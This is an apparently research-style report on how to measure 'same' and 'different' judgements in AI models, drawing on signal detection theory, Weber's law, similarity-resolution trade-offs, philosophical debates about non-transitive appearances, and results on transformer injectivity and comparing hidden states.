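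There is decent evidence that a model's criterion can shift with little change in its sensitivity. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Changing the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% shifted the criterion (c) by 1.19 on average and sensitivity (d') by only 0.14. Reversing the order of the two options shifted c by 0.78 and d' by 0.16. Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate copies of themselves whose hidden states the researchers had pushed towards acting. The training shifted the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity. Neither task involves similarity, so it is still an assumption that criteria for "same" shift as easily.

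A criterion cannot explain every failure. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models whether two photographs showed the same individual animal. The hardest condition paired photographs of different animals that looked alike, and photographs of one animal that looked unlike each other. Seventeen models did worse than chance. Half of the pairs were of each kind, so these models answered "same" more often for two animals than for one, which makes d' negative. A general preference for "same" would have raised both rates without reversing their order. The models were presumably comparing overall appearance rather than identity.

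### Where the noise comes from

People's nervous systems are noisy, so a person can see two identical greens and get slightly different impressions. A neural network's computation is essentially deterministic, so the same prompt normally gives the same hidden states. If a model's internal values have a standard deviation of 0.5, that variation must therefore have a source, and the meaning of d' depends on what the source is.

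Sampling is the most familiar source of randomness in a model's answers, but it acts after the model has computed its probabilities. Let m be the model's score for "different" minus its score for "same". If these are the only possible answers, the probability of "different" at temperature T is 1/(1 + exp(−m/T)). When m = 0.5, this probability is 62% at T = 1, 73% at T = 0.5 and 56% at T = 2. The 50% point stays at m = 0, but raising the temperature flattens the psychometric function.

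The temperature T affects thresholds measured at the 75% level, which the model reaches when the margin m is 1.1 × T. If the margin grows in proportion to the difference between the inputs, halving the temperature halves the measured threshold, even though the network has not changed. A researcher who can see the probabilities can avoid this problem by reporting m itself.

Temperature has more complicated effects when a model writes a free answer. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three models on trivia questions over 168,000 trials and found that temperature did not act as a pure change of criterion. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion, but also raised the AUC for separating right from wrong answers by 0.07 to 0.15, even though the models got fewer questions right. Cacioli attributes the rise to a wider spread in the models' confidence scores, not to a gain in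 knowledge. The scores also varied more for right answers than for wrong ones, so the simple d' formula, which assumes equal spread, did not fit.

Variation in the prompt comes closer to noise in the original sense, because it can change the hidden states. A researcher can reword the question, swap the two inputs, move the squares around the picture or alter a few pixels. Changing the order of the answer options can also have a very large effect. OLMo 2, one of the models Laubrock tested, called 89% of short chat messages AI-written with the options in one order and 0% with them in the other. Averaging over the two orders would produce a smooth psychometric function, but the smoothness would come from mixing two opposite biases.

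The noise depends partly on which variations the researcher chooses. Changing only the wording can give a different d' for the same two greens than changing only the position of the squares, and both values can be correct. A d' for a network is therefore meaningful only with a list of what the researcher varied.

Temperature zero removes the sampling, but answers may still vary slightly. Companies process many users' requests together in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic and hence the rounding. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab eliminated this effect for the open model Qwen3-8B and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs, though the model ran much more slowly. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such numerical variation hardly affects probabilities close to 0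 or 1 but has a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Pairs near the threshold fall in that range, so their answers may flip even when the inputs stay the same.

### Ordered magnitudes and unreliable comparisons

If a model's hidden states arrange numbers on a logarithmic scale, we might expect its comparisons to follow Weber's law. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The study covered 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres.

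Cacioli put each item in five short sentences, averaged its hidden states across them, and measured the distance between every pair of items. Across two models, three kinds of magnitude and the 16 layers in the later half of each network, the distances followed logarithmic differences in magnitude better than plain differences in all 96 combinations. For numbers in Llama, at the layers with the best fit, logarithmic differences explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, while plain differences explained only 14% to 32%. The number of digits contributed separately, but much less than magnitude.

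"Log-compressed" describes this arrangement better than "logarithmic" because the method cannot distinguish a logarithm from other smooth compressions. A power curve, which also squeezes large values together, sometimes fitted the durations better than a logarithm did. Cacioli added a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, after registering the original plan, and it had the same kind of arrangement for numbers.

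The models' answers were much less uniform. In the main task, a model chose the larger of two quantities written in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75.2% when the larger quantity was 5% bigger to 89.2% when it was three times as big. The ratio between the quantities predicted its accuracy better than the absolute difference. After a correction for position bias, its Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36.

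Llama resembles people less than that number suggests. An observer with constant noise on a logarithmic scale and a Weber fraction of 0.20 should get about 57% right when the values differ by 5%, and nearly 100% when one is three times the other. Llama's raw accuracy was well above 57% in the first case and well below 100% in the second. Because its accuracy changed so little with ratio, many of its errors may have had little to do with how close the two values were. It may have misread some of the expressions, for instance. Ratio does affect Llama's answers, but a single Weber fraction describes them poorly.

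Mistral got 74.8% right overall, only slightly less than Llama, but absolute difference predicted its accuracy better than ratio did. Its estimated Weber fraction of 0.53 is hard to interpret because Weber's law assumes that accuracy depends on ratio. Qwen's accuracy did depend on ratio, with a Weber fraction of 0.18, but the confidence interval was 0.04 to 1.53.

Mistral also scored exactly 50% when comparing numbers written in ordinary digits, such as 47 and 83, because it favoured one answer position. Cacioli concludes that it cannot use its number representations to produce answers. That may be too strong, because both models compared digits with at least 97% accuracy in another part of the same study. The prompt format probably contributed to the failure.

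On durations and distances, both models performed at chance, scoring 47% to 50%, even though they had arranged the items in order. The items came in mixed units, so this is not clear proof that comparison requires more than an orderly arrangement. In the hidden states, amounts in the same unit were closer together than equal amounts in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, so the models may have failed to convert the units. Cacioli had originally planned to run a single-unit version if this happened, but did not.

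The base version of Llama, which had not been trained to follow instructions, arranged numbers at least as neatly as the instruction-tuned version. However, it scored 50% on the comparison task because it could not follow the instruction.

The last experiment tested whether the arrangement influences the answers. Cacioli found a direction in the hidden states that tracked the logarithm of a number, pushed the states along it, and compared the effect on the answer with the effect of pushing them in random directions. In the first version, the models compared plain digits. This task was too easy for the push to make a difference, so the informative results come from a follow-up with mixed formats.

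At layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic arrangement was fairly weak, the push changed the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points, about 4.1 times the effect of a random direction. At layer 23, where the arrangement was strongest, the push had only 1.2 times the effect of a random direction. The study gives two figures for the size of the layer-23 effect, 0.1 and 1.1 points, but both are small. The difference between layers was much smaller in Mistral, with ratios of 2.9 at layer 13 and 2.3 at layer 22.

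These results suggest that the layer with the neatest arrangement of magnitudes need not be the one where pushing the hidden state affects the comparison most. They do not rule out a role for the later layers, because the experiment pushed along only one straight direction and a network could use magnitude in other ways. With 4,096 numbers in each hidden state and only 26 magnitudes to fit, many directions would have tracked the logarithm perfectly, and the study did not compare several of them. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

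### The cost of treating neighbours as alike

A low threshold can have a drawback. A system that treats all shades of green as unrelated to each other can identify each shade but cannot tell that two greens are closer to each other than to purple. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) developed a mathematical theory of this conflict between identifying inputs and judging their similarity in *Bound by semanticity*.

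In one model of similarity judgements, a system has a finite resolution ε. Two items have a similarity of 1 if they lie within ε of each other. Beyond that distance, similarity drops to a constant noise level, which is zero in the simplest version. A system with a larger ε therefore treats items that are farther apart as alike.

The theory covers two tasks. In both, the system sees two items and a probe, and chooses one of the items with probability proportional to its similarity to the probe. If both similarities are zero, it is equally likely to choose either. In the identification task, the probe is a copy of one of the items. In the similarity task, the probe is a new item, and the right answer is whichever of the two is closer to it.

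Let b be the share of the space that lies within ε of a typical point, and suppose that this share is the same everywhere, as it is for evenly distributed hues on a colour wheel. In identification, the correct item always has a similarity of 1. The other item falls outside ε with probability 1 − b, and the system is then certain to be right. With probability b it falls inside, and the system has to guess. The chance of success is:

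p_I = (1 − b) + b/2 = 1 − b/2

The similarity task has three cases. With probability 2b(1 − b), exactly one item lies within ε of the probe. It must be the closer one, so the system is right. With probability b², both items lie within ε, and with probability (1 − b)², neither does. The system guesses in both of these cases. Adding them up gives:

p_S = 2b(1 − b) + b²/2 + (1 − b)²/2 = 1/2 + b − b²

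With b = 0.1, the system identifies items correctly 95% of the time but gets only 59% of the similarity questions right. With b = 0.5, both figures are 75%, which is the best it can do on similarity. If b rises to 0.8, accuracy falls to 66% on similarity and 60% on identification, because so many items count as alike that the system usually has to guess.

The theory also covers spaces that are crowded in some places and sparse in others. In these spaces, p_S falls by the variance of b across the space, so similarity questions are harder. Noise lowers both scores. If distant items have a similarity of 0.1 instead of zero, a system with b = 0.5 gets about 70% on each task.

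Adding more items reduces accuracy much more. With n items, the chance of correct identification is (1 − (1 − b)^n)/(nb). For ten items, this is 65% when b = 0.1 but only 20% when b = 0.5. Nurisso and colleagues suggest that people and large models both struggle to keep track of many objects at once because representations that are good for generalising make the objects interfere with one another.

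The authors call the trade-off universal because it does not depend on the shape of the space, though the exact numbers vary with the similarity function. If similarity falls steadily to zero at ε, instead of staying at 1 and then dropping, their formulas for a circle give about 80% on similarity and 85% on identification at b = 0.5, compared with 75% on each for the all-or-nothing version. The trade-off exists in both versions.

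Nurisso and colleagues trained a small network on 50 inputs that it had to compress into 10 dimensions, and it behaved much as the theory predicts. When they trained it only to reproduce its inputs, it got better at identifying them but not at judging their similarity. When they trained it to judge similarity on a circle, it improved at both tasks at first, then kept improving at identification while getting worse at judging similarity. The network had learned a steadily falling similarity function, and the formulas for that shape fitted its results well.

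They also trained an image network to recognise bird species and to judge which species were close evolutionary relatives. Putting more weight on relatedness generally improved those judgements but worsened recognition, though both scores improved at one intermediate setting of the similarity cut-off.

The evidence from language models is harder to interpret. Researchers gave three small models the birth years of two people and asked which person was born closer to a third year. Accuracy fell as the third year moved further from the other two, and they estimated a resolution of about 70 to 80 years.

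Weber's law would predict a similar decline even with no limit on resolution. If the two people were born in 1580 and 1620, the year 1640 is 60 years from one and 20 from the other, a ratio of three to one. The year 1900 is 320 years from one and 280 from the other, a ratio of only 1.14. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a system that has no information about distant years from one that compares distances by their ratio. The same problem affects a test in which two VLMs had to identify which of four shapes was nearest to a red cross. They were accurate when the cross was near the shapes and poor when it was far from all of them, but a cross that far away also tends to be about equally distant from several shapes.

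A colour test gives the theory better support. Nurisso and colleagues showed Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B a picture of 4 to 12 coloured squares, each labelled with a letter, and then a second picture of one target square. The models had to give the letter of the square most similar to the target. When the target exactly matched one of the squares, accuracy fell as the number of squares grew, and the formula for n items could be fitted to the decline.

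The researchers then looked at the models' scores for the wrong letters. Scores were higher for hues close to the target and levelled off for distant ones, as finite resolution predicts. Gemma's scores dropped in roughly a single step, close to the all-or-nothing version of the theory. Those of Qwen, the more accurate model, declined more gradually. Because these are scores for answers, they could reflect the comparison step as much as the states for the individual colours.

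## What non-transitive answers show

Suppose a model calls greens A and B the same, and B and C the same, but calls A and C different. These answers are puzzling because identity is transitive. If A and B put a system into one state, and B and C also put it into one state, then A and C must share that state too. A non-transitive triad could therefore never occur if all of the following were true:

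- The system answers "same" exactly when the two inputs have identical states.
- Each input has the same state whichever input it appears with.
- Noise does not affect the answers.

A triad shows that at least one of these is false, but not which one. What we can conclude about the states depends on which are false.

| What fails | What happened | What follows about the states |
|---|---|---|
| "Same" requires identical states | The system also answers "same" when two states are merely close | A, B and C all have different states |
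| Each input keeps its state | B has one state beside A and another beside C | Both "same" answers may reflect shared states |
| Answers are free of noise | At least one answer came out as it did by chance | Nothing, since all three states may be identical |

When states are fixed and there is no noise, A, B and C must all have different states. If A and B had the same state, comparing A with C would be the same operation as comparing B with C, so the system could not answer "different" to one and "same" to the other. The same reasoning applies to B and C. For example, if the internal values are 0, 0.7 and 1.4 and the criterion for "different" is a gap of 1.0, the system calls neighbours the same because they differ by 0.7, but calls A and C different because they differ by 1.4.

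### The debate about how things look

Philosophers have long argued about the same pattern in human perception. The orthodox view is that "looks the same as" is not transitive. Chuard and Corry, in *Looks Non-transitive!*, trace this view to Nelson Goodman's *The Structure of Appearance* (1951).

In 1968 David Armstrong used three pieces of cloth to argue against sense-data, the inner objects that some philosophers believed we are aware of when we see. A looks exactly like B in colour, and B exactly like C, but the viewer can tell A from C. If sense-data existed, those of A and B should have the same colour, and so should those of B and C. Those of A and C would then have to match too, which contradicts the difference the viewer sees. Armstrong concluded that there are no sense-data.

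Kistler (2013), in *Colours and Appearances as Powers and Manifestations*, shows that the argument threatens looks of any kind. The argument needs only the principles that things that look the same have a look in common, that things that look different have different looks, and that each thing has only one look in normal viewing conditions. Together with a triad, these three principles imply that A and C both do and do not share a look. In 1975, Michael Dummett concluded from such cases that there are no phenomenal qualities, meaning qualities that consist in how things appear. Crispin Wright concluded in the same year that colour words are not observational, so looking at a surface is not enough to establish whether "red" applies to it.

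A less drastic response is to say that a thing can have more than one look. Farkas (2006) points out in *Indiscriminability and the Sameness of Appearance* that Howard Robinson proposed this in 1972. Frank Jackson and R. J. Pinkerton proposed it again in 1973. The colour of a background can change how a patch looks, so B may look one way beside A and slightly different beside C. Both "same" judgements would then be correct, but they wouldn't imply that A and C look the same. Jackson and Pinkerton added that nobody could experience all three patches at once, because B would have to look two colours at the same time. Diana Raffman later took up the same strategy.

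Morrison (2013), in *Anti-Atomism about Color Representation*, objects that this response would make the way colours look too unstable. Someone can compare three paint chips in the same light against the same background, so that only B's neighbour changes, and the two neighbours barely differ. That small change would have to alter how B looks every time, because a single exception would bring the puzzle back. But if changes that small always have an effect, the flicker of a lamp or a small eye movement should also alter how things look, and hardly anything would look the same colour from one moment to the next.

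Delia Graff Fara (2001, published as Delia Graff) defends the transitivity of looking the same in *Phenomenal continua and the sorites*. She argues that without it we would lose truisms such as "if two things look the same and one looks red, so does the other". But if a row of thirty patches runs from red to yellow in steps too small to see, and each patch looks the same as the next, then applying this truism 29 times implies that the yellow patch looks red. Fara's solution is that some neighbouring patches do look different, although we may not notice.

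Fara supports this with the example of a clock's hour hand, which moves a sixth of a degree in 20 seconds but seems to stand still. Perhaps it does appear to move, but by too little for us to notice. Similarly, a friend's newly lightened hair may look different to us before we realise that it does.

Chuard and Corry reply that the two cases differ. We could have noticed the hair, and we do once the friend mentions it, but nobody can notice the hour hand move over 20 seconds, however hard they look. It is doubtful that something we could never notice is part of how things look to us. Chuard and Corry also argue that the truism is compatible with a triad, since the fifth, sixth and seventh patches may all look red even if the fifth and seventh look different. So triads may occur in the row even if Fara is right that some neighbouring patches look different.

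*Perceptual Indiscriminability* (de Clercq and Horsten, 2004) defends non-transitivity with a short proof that needs few assumptions. It assumes that a quantity such as position changes smoothly, and that an observer can tell the first value from the last but cannot tell apart any two values that differ by less than d. If we divide the change into steps smaller than d, there must be a first value in the chain that the observer can tell from the starting value. The observer cannot tell the value just before it from either of these two, yet can tell the two apart, so the three values form a non-transitive triad.

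This is a convincing proof about what an observer can tell apart. It applies to how things look only if two things look the same whenever the observer cannot tell them apart, which Fara denies. Farkas distinguishes sharing an appearance, which is transitive because it means having identical properties, from being unable to tell things apart, which is not transitive.

In an AI system, likewise, answering "same" need not be transitive, but being in the same state always is.

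Farkas also describes a case that a shifting look cannot explain. Someone sees the thirty patches one at a time and judges each to look the same as the one before. Each patch appears only once, so it has only one look, and at least one of the judgements must be wrong. Farkas attributes the error to memory, which does not retain exact shades well enough for a fine comparison.

Benj Hellie introduced the idea of noise to the debate in *Noise and perceptual indiscriminability* (2005). According to Pelling's *Exactness, inexactness, and the non-transitivity of perceptual indiscriminability* (2008), Hellie holds that colour perception represents colours inexactly and that this produces failures of transitivity. Pelling finds the case for inexactness inconclusive, but argues that some experiences demonstrate non-transitivity whether or not they are exact. Inexactness is different from unreliability.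 In Morrison's example, an erratic speedometer may indicate exactly 60 mph even though the driver should not trust it. Similarly, a model's hidden state may be a precise list of numbers that varies with the wording of the prompt.

### Goodman's third item

Goodman accepted that such triads occur and used them to define sameness. On his definition, two items that match each other still differ if a third item matches only one of them. In the triad of greens, C matches B but not A, so A and B differ even though they match when compared directly. Goodman applied this definition to the qualities of experiences. Morrison's *Triangulating How Things Look* examines a version about how coloured objects look.

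Dummett thought that Goodman's method would give people impossible powers. Morrison illustrates this with Eve, who cannot distinguish positions less than a millimetre apart. If two positions are a nanometre apart, a third can be slightly more than a millimetre from one and slightly less than a millimetre from the other. Eve can distinguish the third position from only one of the first two, so Goodman's method implies that she can detect a difference of a nanometre.

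Morrison attributes the problem to noise. The third position is almost exactly at Eve's threshold for both of the others, and near the threshold her answers vary from trial to trial. Telling which side of the threshold a pair falls on is like telling whether a coin is biased. The closer the coin is to fair, the more flips it takes, so under any time limit some differences can't be detected. Morrison notes that this applies to any decision-maker, including a machine, but it may not apply to Goodman's own version, because noise might not interfere with our access to our own experiences.

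With enough trials, comparing two items with a third is nevertheless a far more sensitive test of whether they differ than comparing them with each other. Take the noisy observer from the section on thresholds, with a criterion of 1.0, and suppose that A and B have internal values of 0 and 0.1. The observer calls A and B different 16.1% of the time, compared with 15.7% for identical items. That difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 60,000 trials of each kind. If C has a value of 1.0, the observer calls it different from A 50% of the time and from B 45% of the time, and about 660 trials of each pair are enough. The third item helps because the rate of "different" answers hardly changes with the gap between two items when that gap is near zero, but changes quickly when it is near the criterion. Morrison's limit still applies, since detecting a gap between A and B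 one tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many trials.

A researcher who can read a model's answer probabilities avoids sampling noise. Suppose a model without noise judges two items different when their values differ by more than 1.0. It will judge an item at 1.0005 different from one at 0 but not from one at 0.001. What Dummett found absurd in a person could therefore be true of a network.

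Goodman's method also suits networks because a researcher can compare A with C, then put B in A's place in the prompt and leave everything else unchanged. If the image encoder produced identical numbers for A and B, the answer probabilities would be identical too. Any change in them larger than rounding error therefore means that the model's states for A and B differ. It also means that the difference affects the answer, which a successful probe does not establish. But the difference could come from image compression or a square that is one pixel wider, rather than from colour.

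### Representing the relation itself

Morrison uses the name "atomism" for the natural assumption that a system first represents each colour and then works out how the colours are related. Morrison argues that atomism makes sameness transitive. For example, if you give each of your shoes a number, and the flip-flop has the same number as the pump and the pump has the same number as the sneaker, then all three have the same number.

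Morrison suggests that we represent a chip as charcoal grey by representing it as the same colour as some things, darker than others and lighter than others still. These relations can conflict, as they do in the Penrose staircase, a drawing whose stairs seem to climb all the way round and end where they began. On this view, someone who sees a triad of chips would represent each as dark grey, say, but none as an exact shade.

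Alternatively, we might represent the relations between colours independently of the colours themselves. Someone might represent two chips as slightly different greys and also as exactly the same colour. Morrison rejects this because it implies a difference in people's experience that they cannot detect. That objection has little force for a network, since researchers can record its states without relying on its introspection. Zhang found that comparing two pictures depends on particular attention heads, which also suggests that a network can represent the items well but their relation badly.

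Papineau (2015), in *Can We Really See a Million Colours?*, proposes that people have two kinds of state when they see colours. One puts a single surface into one of perhaps a hundred colour categories, a number Papineau chose for illustration. The other registers how two neighbouring surfaces differ. This would explain why people can tell more than a million colours apart side by side but can reliably match only a few dozen when they see them one after another. Papineau thinks people may never have had a separate response to each shade, whereas the usual explanation is poor memory.

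If Papineau is right, two shades of orange can look different side by side even though each produces the same response on its own. All three members of a triad could also produce the same response when seen alone, with only A and C differing enough for the visual system to register a difference when they are compared. The visual system would need finer information about each surface to do this, which it would then discard. Similarly, three greens might have distinct states in a network's early layers and nearly identical ones in later layers, so a triad does not show at which layer the states differ.

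### Checking whether a state shifts

Nobody can directly check whether B looks different to a person when it is shown beside A than when it is shown beside C. But if a model's weights are published, a researcher can record the model's hidden states for B in both settings.

Morrison found it implausible that every tiny change in a neighbour would alter how a chip looks to a person. In a network, however, changing the first green will normally change the second green's hidden states at least slightly, because they can depend on the first item. The change matters here only if it is large enough to affect the answer.

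If a researcher asks about A and B, then B and C, then A and C, B comes second in one prompt and first in another, and its position alone may change its hidden states. Comparing B after A with B after C is fairer, because B comes second both times. Adding a prompt in which B follows an unrelated purple would show how much any neighbour changes B's hidden states. If each square is a separate picture, the encoder's output for B stays the same, so any change must arise inside the language model. If the squares share a picture, the encoder may mix information between them.

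A researcher can also prevent the shift by writing a prompt that shows all three squares before asking about one pair. The hidden states at the squares' own tokens then cannot depend on which pair the question mentions, so a change in those states cannot explain a triad that still appears. However, the model might form a new representation of B while it processes the question, and that representation could depend on the pair.

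Each question should go into a fresh copy of the conversation. If the context already contains the model's answers that A and B are the same and that B and C are the same, the model might infer that A and C must be the same too. Its answers would then be transitive because of that inference, regardless of its internal states for the three greens.

### The pattern a single threshold leaves

If triads occur because "same" covers states that are merely close, they should follow a pattern. In 1956 the American psychologist R. Duncan Luce described it with what he called a semiorder. Each item x has a value f(x) on a scale, and x counts as greater than y only if

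f(x) > f(y) + δ

where δ is a fixed amount. If neither item counts as greater, they count as the same. Luce's example was a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, but is indifferent between cups that differ by a hundredth of a cube.

In a semiorder, "greater than" is transitive. If x exceeds y by more than δ, and y exceeds z by more than δ, then x exceeds z by more than 2δ. "Same" is not transitive, because two differences smaller than δ can add up to more than δ. The amount δ only has to be constant on the internal scale, so a system that follows Weber's law can also produce a semiorder if f is the logarithm of the input.

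If a system assigns five greens the values 0, 0.7, 1.4, 2.1 and 2.8, and calls two greens the same when their values differ by less than 1.0, it will call only neighbouring greens the same. In a table with the greens in order, the "same" answers form a band along the diagonal. An isolated "same" far from the diagonal would not fit this pattern.

A single threshold on one dimension also rules out some combinations of answers. One item cannot match three others that all differ from one another. The three would each have to lie within 1.0 of the item, so they would span at most 2.0. But three items that are all more than 1.0 apart must span more than 2.0.

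Four items on a single scale also cannot form a ring in which each matches its two neighbours but differs from the item opposite. If W is at 0 and Y, opposite it, is at 1.2, the other two items must lie between 0.2 and 1.0 to be within 1.0 of both. Those two items are opposite each other but at most 0.8 apart, so they must match, which breaks the ring.

The ring is possible in two dimensions. Four greens that vary in both hue and brightness might form a square with sides of 0.8. Neighbouring corners would match, but opposite corners would be 0.8 × √2, or about 1.13, apart, which is too far to match. If a model reliably produces a ring, a single threshold on one dimension cannot explain its answers. The model may be using more than one dimension, or its criterion may vary between pairs.

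### How much a triad proves

Noise can produce a non-transitive triad even when all three states are identical. The noisy observer with a criterion of 1.0 calls two identical items "different" 16% of the time. If its answers are independent, the pattern "same, same, different" has a probability of 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.16, or about 11%, for three identical items. For A, B and C, the observer answers "different" 34% of the time for A and B, 34% for B and C, and 71% for A and C, so the same pattern has a probability of 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.71, or about 31%.

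A single triad is therefore less than three times as likely with the distinct items as with identical ones, which is weak evidence. A hundred runs would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases, because the expected counts are 31 triads for the distinct items and 11 for identical ones, with standard errors of about 5 and 3. But this depends on the criterion, and on deciding in advance which pair should be the different one.

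| Pattern of answers | Items | Criterion 1.0 | Criterion 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A and C "different" | Distinct | 31% | 15% |
| Only A and C "different" | Identical | 11% | 14% |
| Any one pair "different" | Distinct | 44% | 21% |
| Any one pair "different" | Identical | 34% | 43% |

With a criterion of 0.6, the expected pattern is almost equally common for distinct and identical items. If a researcher counts every non-transitive triad, whichever pair is judged different, identical items produce twice as many as distinct ones. A high rate of non-transitive answers can therefore result from noise and a strict criterion for sameness, even when the states do not differ.

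The rate of triads is informative on its own in one case, when it is above 25%. If A and B shared a state, the observer would call C different from each of them at the same rate, p. A triad requires "same" for B and C and "different" for A and C, so its probability would be at most p × (1 − p), which never exceeds 25%. The example's rate is 31%, so A and B cannot share a state if the answers are independent and the states are fixed. However, separating 31% from 25% by two standard errors would take roughly 250 runs.

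Comparing the rates for individual pairs is much more efficient. The observer calls C different from A 71% of the time and from B 34% of the time. With 20 trials of each pair, the expected difference is about two and a half standard errors. This applies Goodman's third-item method to rates, and it still works with a criterion of 0.6, where the rates are 87% and 59%. When answers are independent, the triads add no information beyond the pairs, because a triad's probability is the product of its pairs' probabilities.

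The answers may not be independent in practice. If a researcher asks all three questions in a wording that favours "same", the wording affects all three answers. At temperature zero, a hundred repeats of the same prompts count as one observation. The researcher therefore needs to vary the prompts across trials, using the same variations for every pair. If the model then calls C different from A more often than it calls C different from B, noise common to all the pairs cannot explain the result.

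## Deciding when two internal states count as the same

A non-transitive triad can show that three inputs have distinct internal states, but almost any two inputs to a language model have distinct states. In "the green square is next to another green square", the model computes different numbers for the two occurrences of "green" because more text precedes the second. If two states counted as the same only when their numbers were exactly equal, two occurrences of a word would almost never have the same state.

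### Why exact equality is the wrong test

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this is true of practically all texts. Their theorem is about decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models. It makes four assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum length of a prompt are finite.
- The network uses only real-analytic operations, which are very smooth functions. A function with a sharp corner does not qualify.
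- The initial weights come at random from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these assumptions, any two different prompts s and s′ have different final states r at their last token, with probability one:

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s) ≠ r(s′)

Mathematicians call a function injective if it never gives two different inputs the same output. For a given pair of prompts, the squared distance between the two states is an analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one set of weights that gives the two prompts different states, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore have no chance of giving the two prompts the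 same state. Training does not lead to such weights either, because a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it into a set with no volume.

The theorem also applies to two words in the same text, since the state at any token is the same as it would be if the text ended there.

Von Strauss (2025) notes in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that the argument about training does not strictly hold on real computers, because they round numbers, so the search for actual collisions matters. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that coincided in any model or layer. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last, while their threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states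 and added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. For Gemma 3 1B this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. Their algorithm also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error from GPT-2 Small's hidden states at every position of one layer.

A stray comma is enough to make two texts' internal states differ, so a difference in states doesn't show whether the model treats the texts alike.

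Nikolaou and colleagues leave open whether vision transformers are injective, and *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not injective on arbitrary continuous inputs, which is what an image encoder supplies. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) gives examples of visibly different images that preprocessing, such as resizing, turns into exactly the same numbers before they reach the network, so no later step can tell them apart. Exact equality therefore proves that a model does not distinguish two inputs, but its absence is very weak evidence that the model does.

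### Same within a tolerance

An obvious repair is to count two states as the same when they are close enough. Von Strauss tested how close states come by rounding the hidden states of a large set of texts. With 8 bits per number, which allows about 256 levels, every text kept a distinct last-token state. With 4 bits, or about 16 levels, 1,713 pairs of texts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. (Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding a model's weights to 4 bits, but a network with rounded weights still computes finely graded states.)

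A tolerance also needs a unit, because hidden states tend to get longer with depth, and a distance of 0.01 is smaller relative to their length in a late layer than in an early one. In Llama-3.1-8B, a tolerance of 0.01 would count at least one pair of Nikolaou and colleagues' prompts as the same at the first layer and none at the last. But when von Strauss divided distances by the average length of the states in each layer, the separation of the closest texts stayed roughly constant through the network.

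To set a more meaningful threshold, a researcher can make changes that should not matter, such as moving a green square by a few pixels or rewording the question, and measure how far the state for that green shifts. If the states for two shades of green differ by less than this, there is little reason to treat them as distinct, unless the difference always points in the same direction. Later layers could detect a small but consistent difference despite larger, irregular variation.

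### Where to read the state

Two inputs can produce the same internal states at one layer and different states at another. If the states of all tokens match exactly at some layer, every later layer must match too, but earlier layers may still differ. A match at a single token doesn't guarantee that later layers will match, since the next layer can bring in differences from other tokens.

The choice of token matters most for pictures, because each picture produces many tokens. Qiu and colleagues used a special summary token for the image encoders CLIP and DINOv2, but averaged all the image tokens for Qwen2.5-VL. Averaging can hide a local difference. If a picture gives 200 tokens and a green square covers two of them, a change that shifts both tokens equally moves the average by only a hundredth as much. The answer position has a different problem, because its state mixes both inputs with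 the question.

Surrounding text also shifts the states, so a fair comparison puts both items in the same sentence. Even then, a single cutoff may not suit all items. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) compared pairs of uses in which a word had the same meaning, and found that cosine similarity was about 0.01 lower for each doubling of the word's frequency. At that rate, the similarity would be about 0.1 lower for a word a thousand times as common as another, and a fixed cutoff would wrongly separate more of its uses.

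### Which differences to measure

The effect of subtracting the average vector depends on which states go into the average. In the toy model from the start of the report, with greens at (4, 3) and (3, 4) and a purple at (4, -3), subtracting the average of all three colours lowers the cosine between the greens only from 0.96 to 0.90. But the average of the two greens alone is (3.5, 3.5), and subtracting that leaves (0.5, -0.5) and (-0.5, 0.5), which have a cosine of -1. Any two distinct vectors end up with a cosine of -1 when their own average is subtracted, so the average has to come from a broad set of inputs.

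A cosine over the whole vector also reflects every difference, relevant or not. *Same Space or Not* (2026) tested this with sets of four pictures, one of which contradicted the scene in the other three. For each of 17 image encoders, the researchers picked the picture with the lowest average cosine to the rest. This identified the contradictory picture only 17% to 22% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. People found it 97% of the time. The method presumably failed because a change of viewpoint alters a picture's overall appearance more than a misplaced object does. The encoders may well represent the object in a way that the whole-vector cosine doesn't reveal.

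The alternative is to compare states only along the directions that carry the property of interest, which a probe can find. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) did this for expressions of measurement. For one text-embedding model, e5_large_v2, replacing cosine with a linear probe raised the rank correlation with the actual physical relation from 0.36 to 0.48. Across all the models the gain was much smaller, from 0.33 to 0.36, so cosine was not always the reason for the low correlation. A probe must also be tested on items it was not trained on, because it can fit a small set by chance.

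### A rescaling that reverses the order

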